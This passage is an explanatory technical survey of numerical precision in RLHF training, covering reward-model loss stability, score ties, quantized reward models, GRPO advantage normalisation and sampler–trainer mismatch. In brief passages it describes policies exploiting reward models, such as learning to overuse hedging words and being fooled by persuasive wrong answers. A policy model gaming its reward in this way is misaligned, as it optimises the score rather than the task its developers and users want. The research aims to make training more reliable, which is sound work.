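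### The Bradley–Terry loss

The usual loss, −log σ(d) with d = R_chosen − R_rejected, comes from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. The model assigns each response a positive strength p and assumes people prefer response i to response j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as e^R turns this probability into σ(R_i − R_j), which is a softmax over two scores.

Computing the sigmoid first and then taking its logarithm can fail in FP16 when the reward model scores the wrong response much higher than the right one. At d = −20, σ(d) is about 0.000000002, roughly a thirtieth of the smallest positive FP16 number. It rounds to zero, its logarithm is minus infinity, and the loss is infinite instead of 20. The backward pass then multiplies the logarithm's infinite slope by the sigmoid's slope, which has also become zero, giving NaN. In BF16 and FP32 the same code works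 until d is about −89.

The stable form is

log σ(d) = min(d, 0) − log(1 + exp(−|d|)).

The exponent is never positive, so nothing overflows. At d = −20 the first term is −20 and the second is almost zero, which gives the correct loss. Lambert uses PyTorch's `logsigmoid` in his example code and also gives an equivalent formula, log(1 + exp(R_rejected − R_chosen)). Implemented as written, that formula overflows in FP16 once the rejected response scores more than about 11 above the chosen one. Direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on pairs without a separate reward model, needs the same precaution because its loss is also a log-sigmoid.

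The gradient with respect to d is −σ(−d), so each pair influences training with a weight of σ(−d). The weight is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.0067 at d = 5 and 0.000045 at d = 10. A misranked pair at d = −20 has a weight of 1. Pairs with a large positive d therefore contribute very little even in exact arithmetic, and in FP16 their weight becomes exactly zero at about d = 17. If a program computes the weight in BF16 as 1 − 1/(1 + e^(−d)), the result is zero above d = 5.5, the same threshold as for softmax collapse. Losing these weights does little harm by itself because the model already ranks the pairs correctly.

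In exact arithmetic the weight never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing scores apart. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, found that Bradley–Terry training makes the sizes of the model's internal representations vary excessively. They added a penalty that pulls the sum of the scores in each batch towards zero, which restrains extreme scores. They wanted reward models that generalise better and did not study precision, but the penalty could also help in BF16, which resolves small differences poorly when all the scores are far from zero. The loss alone does not prevent this, because adding the same constant to every score leaves it unchanged. The penalty does not fully prevent it either, because a batch can sum to zero while the scores for one prompt all lie near 20.

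Rounding the scores themselves has little effect on this training. For scores near 5, rounding changes d by at most 0.031, and the sigmoid's slope is never more than 0.25, so the weight of a pair changes by less than 0.008. The same rounding matters much more when the scores are used to choose between responses.

### Ties between rounded scores

Between 4 and 8, adjacent BF16 numbers are 0.03125 apart. Scores of 5.00 and 5.01 both round to 5.00. Scores of 5.015 and 5.016 round to 5.00 and 5.03125 because they lie on opposite sides of the midpoint between those values. Rounding therefore removes a difference of 0.010 and makes a difference of 0.001 about thirty times larger. In FP16, the first pair stays distinct and the second pair rounds to the same value.

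Rounding two scores to the nearest representable number can make them equal, but it can't reverse their order. The order can reverse only if errors earlier in the network affect the two responses differently.

Ties matter most in best-of-n selection, in which the policy generates n responses and the program keeps the one with the highest score. In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) scored 64 candidate solutions to each of 1,000 mathematics problems. Almost every candidate text was unique, but the BF16 scores took only 32 to 39 distinct values per problem, and two or more candidates shared the top score on 12 to 15 percent of problems. In those cases, the program picked the tied candidate that came first in the list. The study measured these ties directly on learned reward models, but without FP32 scores for comparison.

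Ties can also distort a benchmark's accuracy. If the scoring program requires the chosen response to score strictly higher, it counts every tie as a mistake. If it picks the first response when scores are equal, and the file always lists the chosen response first, it counts every tie as correct.

Search systems have the same problem. In *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval*, Yang, Jang and colleagues (2025) tested models that score documents by relevance to a query. Reordering tied documents could change one BF16 model's result on a standard ranking measure by 25.6 points out of 100. The usual evaluation gave that model 75.0 points and another model 74.5, but averaging over all orders of the tied documents gave 68.4 and 74.2. The usual evaluation overstated all the BF16 results, probably because the datasets tend to list relevant documents first.

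Yang and colleagues removed most of the ties by running only the final scoring step in FP32. The 25.6-point range shrank to 1.1 points, and to zero for two models that score a document with a dot product. A reward model's last layer also computes a dot product, between its weights and the internal representation of the last token, so an FP32 score head should break most ties too. The program has to convert both vectors before multiplying them, because converting the finished score would not undo the rounding.

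### Scores that change with batch size and padding

The RewardBench benchmark measures how often a reward model prefers the better of two responses. In 2024, a user reported that one model's accuracy on a preference dataset changed with batch size, from 0.429 at a batch size of 1 to 0.476 at 2 and 0.480 at 3. The benchmark's developers described their search for the cause in Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*.

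Much of the variation they found came from bugs. They gave a DeBERTa model five copies of the same text in one FP16 batch, and its scores ranged from −1.98 to −2.74, a difference hundreds of times the spacing between FP16 numbers in that range. The software library did not handle batches properly for that architecture. With some other models, truncation removed the final token, from which the library was supposed to read the score. For the model in the original complaint, turning off truncation and moving the padding to the left reduced the accuracy gap between batch sizes 1 and 5 from 4.6 points to 0.1.

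Avoiding FP16 helped, but some variation remained, so FP16 rounding was at most part of the cause. A correctly implemented model scored 0.764 with a batch size of 1 and 0.776 with a batch size of 20, a net change of 11 pairs out of 985. Interconnects concluded that an error of 1 to 3 percent was unavoidable in most results of this kind.

Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, separated rounding from other causes of changed predictions in 180 small text classifiers. In FP32, changing the batch size or shape changed no labels. In BF16, it moved up to 56.7 percentage points of probability between classes, and labels changed mostly where the leading classes were nearly tied. Padding changed about 10 percent of labels for a reason unrelated to rounding. The GPT-2 classifiers used left padding and counted each token's position from the start of the padded row, so extra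 padding gave the real tokens different positions. The same change altered no labels in Qwen3, which uses rotary position encoding. Left padding is therefore probably safe for reward models built on recent language models, but not for every older one.

A closer parallel to a score head is a probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's internal representations as input. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that changing the batch size shifted a Gemma model's BF16 representations by a median of 0.49 percent, slightly more than the 0.44 percent difference between FP32 and BF16 at a fixed batch size. For Llama and Qwen models, the shift was nearly eight times smaller in FP16 than in BF16, about the reduction expected from FP16's three extra fraction bits.

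*Factorized Context Attention* (2026) measured how much batch size changes a model's scores. It used Qwen3-4B to score the options in 225 multiple-choice questions, with BF16 logits spaced 0.125 apart. Processing sequences in batches of eight instead of one at a time shifted an option's score by a median of 0.25 and at most 1.75, and changed five or six answers, depending on the scoring method. Repeating the same batch gave identical scores, so the differences came from the batch shape, which alters the order in which the processor adds numbers.

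These three studies did not test reward models, but reward models use the same kinds of layers. If a reward model's scores changed by 0.25 depending on the batch, this noise from the lower layers would be eight times the spacing between BF16 values near 5. An FP32 score head would then separate tied responses, but noise would partly determine their ranking.

### Reward models with 4-bit weights

Shewale and colleagues also converted the weights of eight reward models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, to 4 bits and compared each model's preferences with those of its BF16 version on 2,985 RewardBench pairs. The preferred response changed in 1.1 to 12.3 percent of pairs, depending on the model and conversion method.

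Accuracy can hide these changes. A one-billion-parameter Llama model scored 88.41 percent in BF16 and 88.38 percent in the 4-bit NF4 format, yet 119 of its decisions changed, 60 from right to wrong and 59 from wrong to right.

Most of the pairs that flipped order had close BF16 scores. If the conversion adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to a score difference m, the pair flips with probability Φ(−|m|/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A pair separated by one standard deviation flips 16 percent of the time, and a pair separated by two flips about 2 percent of the time. At least 89 percent of the observed flips were in pairs separated by less than two standard deviations, though the formula overestimated the total number of flips in every case. Small models had more flips because more of their pairs were within two standard deviations. With NF4, 25 percent of pairs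 were this close for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, compared with 7 percent for the 8-billion-parameter model.

For these two models, s was about 1, which is some thirty times the BF16 spacing near 5, so BF16 should cause far fewer flips. The same reasoning suggests that those flips would also occur mainly among close pairs, but Shewale and colleagues used BF16 as their reference and did not test this.

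In best-of-64 selection, the NF4 version of the Llama model picked a different candidate from the BF16 version on 50 percent of problems. About a third of these disagreements involved a tie for the top score. The final answer differed on only 4.5 percent of problems, because many candidates reached the same answer. The difference in accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance. This is reassuring for mathematics, but open-ended responses do not share a final answer, so choosing a different candidate changes the output.

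Deliberately misleading responses caused more problems. Shewale and colleagues paired correct solutions with wrong but persuasive ones. Simple rounding of the 0.6-billion-parameter model's weights to 4-bit integers raised its failure rate from 5.9 to 10.5 percent. But NF4 lowered the failure rate in a second family of reward models. Whether quantization helps or hurts therefore needs to be tested for each model, especially before RLHF, where the policy learns to exploit whatever the reward model overrates.

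### How group normalisation magnifies one rounding step

When GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, implementations usually add a small constant ε to the divisor so that eight equal rewards give advantages of zero instead of zero divided by zero.

Suppose that seven responses score 5.00 and rounding puts the eighth one step h higher, at 5.03125. The mean rises by h/8, so the eighth response is 7h/8 above it and the others are h/8 below. The population standard deviation is √7 h/8. Dividing by it cancels h and leaves an advantage of √7 ≈ 2.65 for the eighth response and −1/√7 ≈ −0.38 for the others. These advantages would be the same for a step of 0.001 or 10, provided that ε is much smaller than the standard deviation.

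*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) derives the same result with the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight and gives advantages of 2.47 and −0.35. A group with one correct answer scored 1 and seven wrong answers scored 0 gets the same advantages. A reward difference of a single rounding step can therefore affect the policy update as much as the only correct answer in a group.

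*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two responses per group, normalisation keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards. BF16 rounds scores of 5.00 and 5.01 to the same value, so both responses get an advantage of zero and the pair gets no update. It rounds 5.015 and 5.016 to different values, so those responses get advantages of −1 and +1 and the pair gets the full update, even though its true difference is smaller.

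This amplification also occurs with FP32 scores. FP32 removes the false differences created by BF16 rounding, but a true difference of 0.001, or a random one from the layers below, still produces advantages of 2.65 and −0.38. Exact ties also become rare, so groups that would have had zero advantages in BF16 now produce full-size updates. An FP32 score head makes advantages follow the reward model's output more closely, which helps only if the small differences in that output are meaningful.

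*RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a related bound. Under GRPO's normalisation, the smallest possible squared error in the gradient estimate is inversely proportional to the variance of a prompt's rewards. Halving the standard deviation of the rewards therefore quadruples the bound if the noise stays the same.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) compares GRPO with and without division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, using a Bradley–Terry-style reward model. Omitting the division improved both the quality and the diversity of the responses, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and noise-free. This supports the argument that normalisation amplifies noise in closely spaced scores, although the experiment did not separate rounding from the reward model's other errors.

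### Changing the normalisation

The table works out the advantages for seven equal scores and one higher score under several rules, using the population standard deviation.

| Rule | One score 0.031 higher | One score 1 higher |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by the group's standard deviation, ε = 0.000001 | 2.65 and −0.38 | 2.65 and −0.38 |
| Same, with ε = 0.1 | 0.25 and −0.04 | 2.03 and −0.29 |
| Divide by the whole batch's standard deviation, here 2 | 0.014 and −0.002 | 0.44 and −0.06 |
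| No division | 0.027 and −0.004 | 0.88 and −0.13 |
| Drop uniform groups, then divide as in the first row | 2.65 and −0.38 | 2.65 and −0.38 |

The code for *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a study of noisy rewards, uses ε = 0.000001. This prevents division by zero but is too small to suppress a BF16 step. A constant of 0.1 suppresses the step and keeps most of the larger signal. But ε is in the same units as the rewards, so a value that suits one reward model can be wrong for another. In an example from *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one reward model scored a set of answers from about −1 to −22, while another scored them from 0.03 to 0.08. A constant of 0.1 would hardly affect the first model's advantages but would shrink the second's to about a sixth of their size.

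A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, which preserves the true size of each difference. Prompts with widely spread scores then dominate the update, and the size of the gradient depends on the reward model's scale. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) argues that keeping the division evens out the contributions of different prompts, which lowers the variance of the gradient and makes training steadier. The division works well when a small spread in scores reflects consistent performance, but not when it reflects noise.

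Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch is a compromise. It adjusts to the reward model's scale without magnifying the small reward differences within a nearly uniform group, but prompts whose rewards vary widely still count for more than the rest.

The variant DAPO drops groups whose scores have zero standard deviation (*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, 2026). With learned scores, this test for exact equality misses almost every uninformative group. It catches eight tied BF16 scores but not seven tied scores and one a step higher, and in FP32 it would rarely catch anything. A minimum standard deviation would work better, but it needs tuning, as ε does, and it discards real differences below the threshold.

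*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) compares two of these remedies on long tasks in which an agent seldom succeeds. When every attempt in a group failed, all the variation in reward came from a tiny auxiliary reward, which normalisation amplified into a full-size signal that ruined training. Removing the division prevented the collapse, while skipping the all-failure groups only partly rescued training. The amplification works the same way with a learned preference score, although the reward here was not one.

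Best-of-n selection has a simpler remedy because it only needs to identify the top candidate. Shewale and colleagues scored 32 candidates with a 4-bit model, then rescored the close contenders in BF16. Rescoring a quarter of the candidates recovered about 80 percent of the accuracy lost to the 4-bit weights. GRPO uses every score in the group, so it would have to rescore every candidate.

### Clipping, whitening and value heads

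Reward clipping limits scores to a fixed range so that a few extreme values can't dominate an update. It also sets every score beyond a limit to that limit. If a policy improves until most of its responses score above the upper limit, clipping removes the differences between their scores.

Whitening subtracts the mean of a batch of rewards and divides by the standard deviation, usually across many prompts. The program should compute both in FP32. A common shortcut calculates the variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. For scores near 20 with a standard deviation of 0.1, this shortcut subtracts 400 from 400.01. BF16 values near 400 are 2 apart, so the result is usually zero, and if rounding makes it negative, its square root is NaN. Even in FP32, one extreme score can inflate the standard deviation and shrink every other advantage in the batch.

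PPO's value network also produces a score for each token, and the advantage depends on how this prediction changes from one token to the next. Suppose the prediction starts at 5 and rises by 0.005 per token. In BF16 it stays the same for several tokens and then jumps by 0.031. The total rise is nearly right, but the advantage calculation attributes it to the tokens where the rounded value changes. An FP32 value head would avoid this rounding, again without correcting errors in the layers below.

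Measurements of value heads are scarce. *BitRL* (2026) tests reinforcement learning with 1-bit language models on games and control tasks. The models kept 91.7 percent of FP16 performance overall but only 87.9 percent on continuous control. The paper attributes the gap to noisy value estimates. One-bit weights are much coarser than BF16, so this result is weak evidence about ordinary PPO.

### When fine differences are noise

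Preserving every digit of a reward score makes sense only if the digits carry information, and Viswanathan and colleagues argue that many do not. They call a reward model oversensitive if it gives different scores to equally good responses. For example, a policy asked to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019 could give any of several correct answers. The reward model Skywork V1 gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, although both had won. It gave Jack Sock, who had not won, −18.8, slightly above Farah.

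Viswanathan and colleagues tested whether reward models give equal scores to equally good answers, using prompts with several such answers. They counted two scores as equal if the difference was less than 10 percent of the spread of scores for that prompt. Skywork V1 ranked good answers above bad ones 99 percent of the time but gave equally good answers equal scores only 42 percent of the time. Ordinary benchmarks mostly don't detect this weakness because they are built on the assumption that one response in each pair is better.

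Their remedy runs the reward model four times, each time with a small random part of the network switched off, to estimate how uncertain each score is. It then clusters responses whose scores probably differ by less than a chosen amount and gives every response in a cluster the same whole-number score. If all eight responses fall into one cluster, their advantages are zero. The extra runs reduced training throughput by about 13 percent.

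To test whether oversensitivity harms a policy, they trained reward models on pairs that mostly favoured following instructions, while the rest favoured hedging words such as "possibly". When hedging made up 20 percent of the pairs, a policy trained on the raw scores hedged increasingly and became worse at the task. Clustering limited the hedging and preserved task performance. Clipping the most extreme 20 percent of rewards worked well when hedging made up 10 percent of the pairs but failed badly at 20 percent.

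They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO and four existing reward models. In 24 comparisons of raw and clustered scores, clustering did better by more than one standard deviation in 10 and showed no clear difference in the other 14. Clustering therefore often helps, but the evidence that it never hurts is weak because each comparison had only three runs per method. With Skywork V2 and the stronger KL penalty, one failed clustered run lowered the average mathematics score from 51.6 to 33.4, but the runs varied so much that this did not count as a loss.

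BF16 rounding merges nearby scores, as clustering does, but it is a poor substitute. For Skywork V1, clustering treats differences of up to about 10 as potentially insignificant, while BF16 values between 16 and 32 are only 0.125 apart, so rounding removes almost none of the reward model's oversensitivity. Rounding boundaries are also fixed, so two responses whose scores differ by 0.001 can still round to different values, however uncertain those scores are.

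## Making the sampler and the trainer agree on probabilities

At the start of a training step, the sampler and the trainer hold the same weights but compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. For most tokens the difference is a few percent or less, but over a response of several thousand tokens it can compound to a factor of ten or more. Experiments since 2025 have shown that this mismatch can make a training run collapse. Engineers can shrink it by using a more precise number format, remove part of it by rounding at the same points in both programs, or remove all of it by making both programs do identical arithmetic. Almost all the experiments below rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems, checked by rule, but the causes of the mismatch do not depend on the source of the reward.

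### Why equal weights give unequal probabilities

The result of floating-point addition depends on the order of the terms. In Python, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because 0.1 + 10²⁰ rounds to 10²⁰, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals.

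Every layer of a language model contains long sums. A kernel, the program that carries out one operation on a graphics processor, divides this work among many cores. When the batch is large, each core can add up whole rows from start to finish. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum into pieces and combines the partial totals at the end. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the result.

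During text generation, the same prompt can give different results because the server batches each request with whatever other requests have arrived. Thinking Machines Lab showed that the cause is usually not cores finishing in an unpredictable order, which is a common explanation. When the lab repeated one matrix multiplication on the same inputs, it got identical bits every time. It also sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token, and got 80 different completions. All 1,000 outputs matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

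In RLHF, the sampler's batch shrinks as responses finish, while the trainer processes complete sequences in its own batches, so the two rarely add numbers in the same order. Attention also differs because the sampler caches the keys and values of earlier tokens, while the trainer processes all positions at once. For example, a kernel that works in blocks of 32 tokens and treats cached and new tokens separately needs three blocks for 80 cached tokens and two for 48 new ones. A kernel with the same block size that receives all 128 tokens together needs four, so its block boundaries and partial sums are different.

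The two programs may also use different kernels for the same operation. For example, vLLM computes attention's query, key and value projections in one matrix multiplication, while Hugging Face's Transformers library, which many trainers use, may run three (Ke, Cai and Wang, 2026, *Where Rounding Happens Matters*).

Another cause is the place where a program rounds. If an operation f feeds an operation g, separate kernels store the result of f in BF16 and then load it again for g. A fused kernel does both operations in one pass and can keep the intermediate value in FP32. Writing R for rounding to BF16, the two results are

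R(g(R(f(x)))) and R(g(f(x))).

Suppose f adds 0.003 to 1 and g subtracts 1. The separate kernels round 1.003 to 1 and return 0, while the fused kernel returns about 0.003. Both outputs are BF16 numbers, so a program that checked only the formats of the stored tensors would miss the difference.

### How token errors add up over a response

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (Zhong, Ling and colleagues, 2026) compares the sampler's and trainer's log-probabilities along one sentence of a solution by the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. They were almost equal at most positions, but where the sampler continued "The problem states" with "that", the trainer's most likely token was a colon followed by a blank line, with a probability of 0.56. In a run with a smaller Qwen model, the average log-probability gap per batch was small,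 but the largest gaps were close to 1.0, meaning that one program gave the token nearly three times the probability the other did.

Rounding errors fall in both directions, so it might seem that they would cancel over a long response. They cancel only partly, because the sampler more often chooses the tokens whose probabilities it has rounded upwards. The average of

log μ(y_t) − log π_θ(y_t)

over tokens drawn from the sampler's distribution μ is an estimate of the KL divergence from μ to π_θ, and that divergence is never negative. For small errors it equals about half the variance of the token errors.

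Ke and colleagues measured an average log-probability gap of 0.00065 per token for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, which corresponds to a typical token error of about 0.036. Its responses averaged about 5,600 tokens, so the gap for a whole response averaged 3.65. The sampler therefore typically gave a response about 38 times (e^3.65) the probability that the trainer gave it. Qwen3-8B-Base had smaller token errors and wrote shorter responses, of about 1,070 tokens, so its gap averaged 0.40, a factor of 1.5.

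These factors distort the policy gradient. In theory, the trainer should average A(y) ∇log π_θ(y) over responses y drawn from π_θ. The responses come from μ instead, and the average becomes

E_{y∼μ}[A(y) ∇log π_θ(y)] = E_{y∼π_θ}[(μ(y)/π_θ(y)) A(y) ∇log π_θ(y)].

Each response therefore counts in proportion to μ(y)/π_θ(y), a weight that should be 1. A larger batch makes the estimate less noisy but does not remove this bias. Multiplying each response's contribution by the inverse ratio π_θ(y)/μ(y) removes the bias in principle, but the ratios vary so widely that trainers usually truncate or mask the extreme ones.

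Correcting the gradient still leaves what Qi and colleagues call the deployment gap. The trainer improves the weights for its own arithmetic, but the sampler's arithmetic produces the next batch and, later, the answers that users receive. Zhong and colleagues looked for this effect in the first ten updates of a run on grade-school mathematics. With an ordinary sampler, 17.3 percent of token log-probabilities moved against the sign of their advantage after the update. They report that none did when the sampler and trainer agreed exactly. This is surprising because all tokens share the same weights, so an update that moves one token's log-probability the right way can easily move another's the wrong way. Other teams should repeat the measurement before relying on it.

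### Switching both programs to FP16

Qi and colleagues propose using FP16 for both the sampler and the trainer. Its values are spaced eight times more finely than BF16's, so small differences between the two programs cause less disagreement in their probabilities.

The first test of the idea involved no training. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B generated 32 responses to each question in two sets of competition problems, and the trainer recomputed the log-probabilities with the same weights. In BF16, the gap between the sampler's and trainer's log-probabilities grew markedly with response length. In FP16, the gap was about 24 times smaller. An eightfold reduction in token errors would shrink the gap's random spread eightfold and its average, which depends on the variance, 64-fold, so a 24-fold reduction is plausible.

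Running the model in FP16 instead of BF16 did not make it better at mathematics. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, it scored 50.4 percent on one problem set in BF16, 50.6 percent in FP16 and 51.5 percent in FP32. Any advantage of FP16 in reinforcement learning must therefore come from training.

To measure that advantage, Qi and colleagues built a test that a sound algorithm should pass. Ordinary problem sets include some problems the model always solves and some it can never solve, so a low score is hard to interpret. They had the same model attempt every problem in the MATH dataset 40 times and kept the 1,460 it solved between 20 and 80 percent of the time. An algorithm passes if its training accuracy on these problems settles above a high threshold, such as 95 percent. In each round, they generated eight responses to each of 64 problems and made four updates.

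In BF16, GRPO's accuracy peaked at 73 percent in verl and 84 percent in Oat, another training library, and then collapsed. Truncated token-level importance weights raised the peaks to 82 and 88 percent but only delayed the collapse. Masked whole-response weights kept training stable, but learning was slow and accuracy never exceeded 95 percent. FP16 runs reached 99 percent. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which was not part of the training data, the FP16 model scored 39 percent and the best BF16 model scored 34 percent.

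With FP16, the choice of algorithm hardly mattered, because corrections have little effect when π_θ and μ nearly agree. Even the plain policy gradient with an unmodified importance ratio, which is usually too noisy for long responses, did better in FP16 than every corrected method did in BF16.

In the BF16 runs that collapsed, the mismatch between the sampler and the trainer grew before the collapse. For some tokens, the probability approached 1 in one program and 0 in the other, although both held the same weights. Rounding alone would not normally cause such a large disagreement in a healthy model, so training had apparently moved the weights to where small errors have large effects. Qi and colleagues suspect a bias in the optimisation but did not identify it.

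The experiments also changed the number format of the sampler and the trainer one at a time. With the trainer in BF16, a more precise sampler kept the run stable for longer. An FP32 sampler prevented the collapse, but generation was nearly three times slower. Using FP16 for both gave the smallest mismatch and almost 100 percent accuracy, with no loss of speed.

FP16 also helped outside the test. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, trained more stably and reached higher accuracy in FP16 with each of three algorithms. FP16 brought the same improvements to a small model trained with LoRA, which learns a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones fixed. In BF16, that model collapsed after about 600 steps. OctoThinker-3B, which descends from Meta's Llama models, became unstable in BF16 after about 150 steps. A dense Qwen model with 14 billion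 parameters did not collapse in BF16, but its reward rose much faster in FP16.

Qi and colleagues do not claim that FP16 is always the best choice, and they acknowledge that its limited range could cause overflow in extremely large models. They expect engineers to solve this because large models have trained successfully in 8-bit formats. None of their own models had more than 30 billion parameters, so this expectation remains untested.

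### Rounding in the same places

Ke and colleagues kept BF16 and investigated which differences between the sampler and the trainer harm training. PyTorch can run a model in eager mode, which executes operations one by one, or compile it first, which fuses many of them. The researchers tested all four combinations of these modes across the sampler and the trainer, using Qi and colleagues' 1,460 problems.

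| Sampler | Trainer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled | Compiled | Stable |
| Eager | Eager | Stable |
| Compiled | Eager | Improved, then collapsed |
| Eager | Compiled | Improved, then collapsed |

Agreement between the sampler and the trainer mattered more than the precision of either. Switching the sampler from compiled to eager mode, which matched the trainer, fixed a failing run even though the sampler then rounded more often and the trainer was unchanged.

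Ke and colleagues then examined the compiled and eager versions of vLLM to find where fusion moved the rounding. In Qwen models they found three such regions:

- RoPE, or rotary position embedding, rotates the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on the token's position. Some Qwen models also normalise these vectors just before the rotation. Fused code keeps the products and sums in FP32 and rounds only the rotated vectors.
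- SwiGLU, part of each feed-forward layer, passes one set of values through a smooth gating function and multiplies the result by another set. Eager code rounds the gate before the multiplication.
- Residual RMSNorm adds a layer's output to the model's running representation and rescales the sum by its root mean square. Eager code rounds the sum before rescaling it.

They changed the trainer to keep these intermediate values in FP32, as the compiled sampler does, and round them at the end of each region. They left the matrix multiplications, attention kernels and loss unchanged. The table gives the estimated KL divergence per token, in ten-thousandths, with responses and weights held fixed.

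| Model | Default BF16 | RoPE aligned | All three aligned | Reduction with all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6.54 | 5.10 | 4.87 | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 7.45 | 7.19 | 6.77 | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 3.76 | 3.42 | 3.29 | 12.5% |

Ke and colleagues made three changes to align the sampler and the trainer, but most of the divergence remained. Aligning RoPE accounted for 77 to 92 percent of the reduction, averaged over every possible order of the changes. Aligning SwiGLU alone slightly increased the divergence in both Qwen3 models, perhaps because its error had been offsetting an error elsewhere.

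These modest reductions had a large effect on training. Ke and colleagues trained four Qwen-family models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. With the default settings, every model improved and then lost accuracy. None collapsed when all three regions were aligned, and aligning the RoPE path alone also prevented collapse in every run. The result held for the DeepSeek model on a second set of mathematics problems.

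The RoPE change added 0.90 to 2.04 percent to the time for a forward and backward pass and did not raise peak memory. Aligning all three regions added 5.33 to 10.92 percent to that time and up to 0.89 gibibytes to peak memory per processor. These timings exclude generation, which often takes up much of an RLHF step, so the percentage increase in time for the whole step is smaller.

Removing a few percent of the divergence can be enough to prevent a collapse. For Qwen3-1.7B, the RoPE change removed only 3.4 percent. Ke and colleagues suggest that errors in different places affect the weight updates differently, which would make the average divergence a poor predictor of collapse. They point to the regularity of the errors as a possible reason. Most BF16 rounding errors are spread almost evenly between neighbouring representable numbers, so they can average out. In the three regions, the values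 tend to fall at particular points between representable numbers, so their errors are more regular and could add up in one direction, as Qiu and Yao found in flash attention. But this pattern was strongest in the residual sums, and aligning RoPE helped more than aligning those sums, so the regularity of the errors can't be the whole explanation.

Compiling the trainer as well would also match the rounding, but responses of varying length can force recompilation, and the compiled code may still differ from vLLM's in its kernels and order of addition. Aligning selected regions by hand avoids this, but someone has to inspect the operations of each new model architecture. Ke and colleagues tested only Qwen-family models on mathematics.

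### Making the arithmetic identical

The sampler and the trainer can produce exactly the same bits if they round in the same places and add in the same order. The sampler must first produce the same output every time it gets the same input. This requires batch-invariant kernels, which add up each row in the same order however many other rows the batch contains. Thinking Machines Lab wrote such kernels for the three kinds of operation that contain sums.

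For RMSNorm, one core handles each row from start to finish, even if a small batch leaves other cores idle. For matrix multiplication, the program uses a single kernel configuration for all sizes, which made it about 20 percent slower than NVIDIA's library. Attention is harder, because one core is too slow for a long cache. Kernels normally divide the cache into enough equal pieces to keep the processor busy, for example 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250. The lab instead fixed the size of the pieces. In this example, a size of 256 gives three pieces of 256 tokens and one of 232, and the boundaries no longer depend on how busy the processor is.

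With these kernels, all 1,000 completions of the Feynman prompt were identical. Generating 1,000 short responses with Qwen3-8B took 55 seconds instead of 26, though a better attention kernel reduced this to 42. Much of the slowdown came from unoptimised code. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the inference engine SGLang adopted the same approach.

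A repeatable sampler can still disagree with the trainer, so Thinking Machines Lab changed the trainer to match the sampler and ran reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The KL divergence between the two stayed at exactly zero, and training went smoothly. In a run with neither exact agreement nor any correction, the reward collapsed at about the time the divergence spiked, near step 318. Correcting the mismatch with importance weighting also kept training stable, with a divergence of around 0.001 and occasional spikes.

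Large models raise another difficulty because the sampler often splits a single matrix multiplication across several processors (tensor parallelism). Each processor sums its share of the terms, and then the processors combine their partial sums. A trainer that splits the work differently adds the terms in a different order, even with batch-invariant kernels. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, use a tree to keep the order the same. The kernel adds neighbouring blocks in pairs, then adds the resulting sums in pairs, and so on. The additions are the same whether one processor computes the whole tree or four processors each compute a branch. In Zhang and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, the divergence fell to zero, and they report higher rewards than with batch-invariant kernels alone.

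Exact agreement is also the best way to study the mismatch's effects, because it removes the mismatch without changing the algorithm or the number format. Zhong and colleagues built a sampler, VeXact, that uses the trainer's model code and batch-invariant kernels, and compared it with vLLM. They began with REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method that makes one update per batch and has no clipping to obscure the result.

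On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the run with vLLM improved until about step 280 and then declined. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on AIME problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The run with VeXact kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME score of 0.534. Runs on a dense 1.7-billion-parameter model differed in the same way.

They repeated the comparison with GRPO. VeXact held the training reward at about 0.93. With vLLM, the reward eventually fell almost to zero when the trainer recomputed the old log-probabilities, and to about 0.4 when it used those vLLM had recorded. VeXact also stayed stable with other random seeds and with a small Llama model. This is strong evidence that the mismatch alone can make a run fail, at least on mathematics problems with responses thousands of tokens long.

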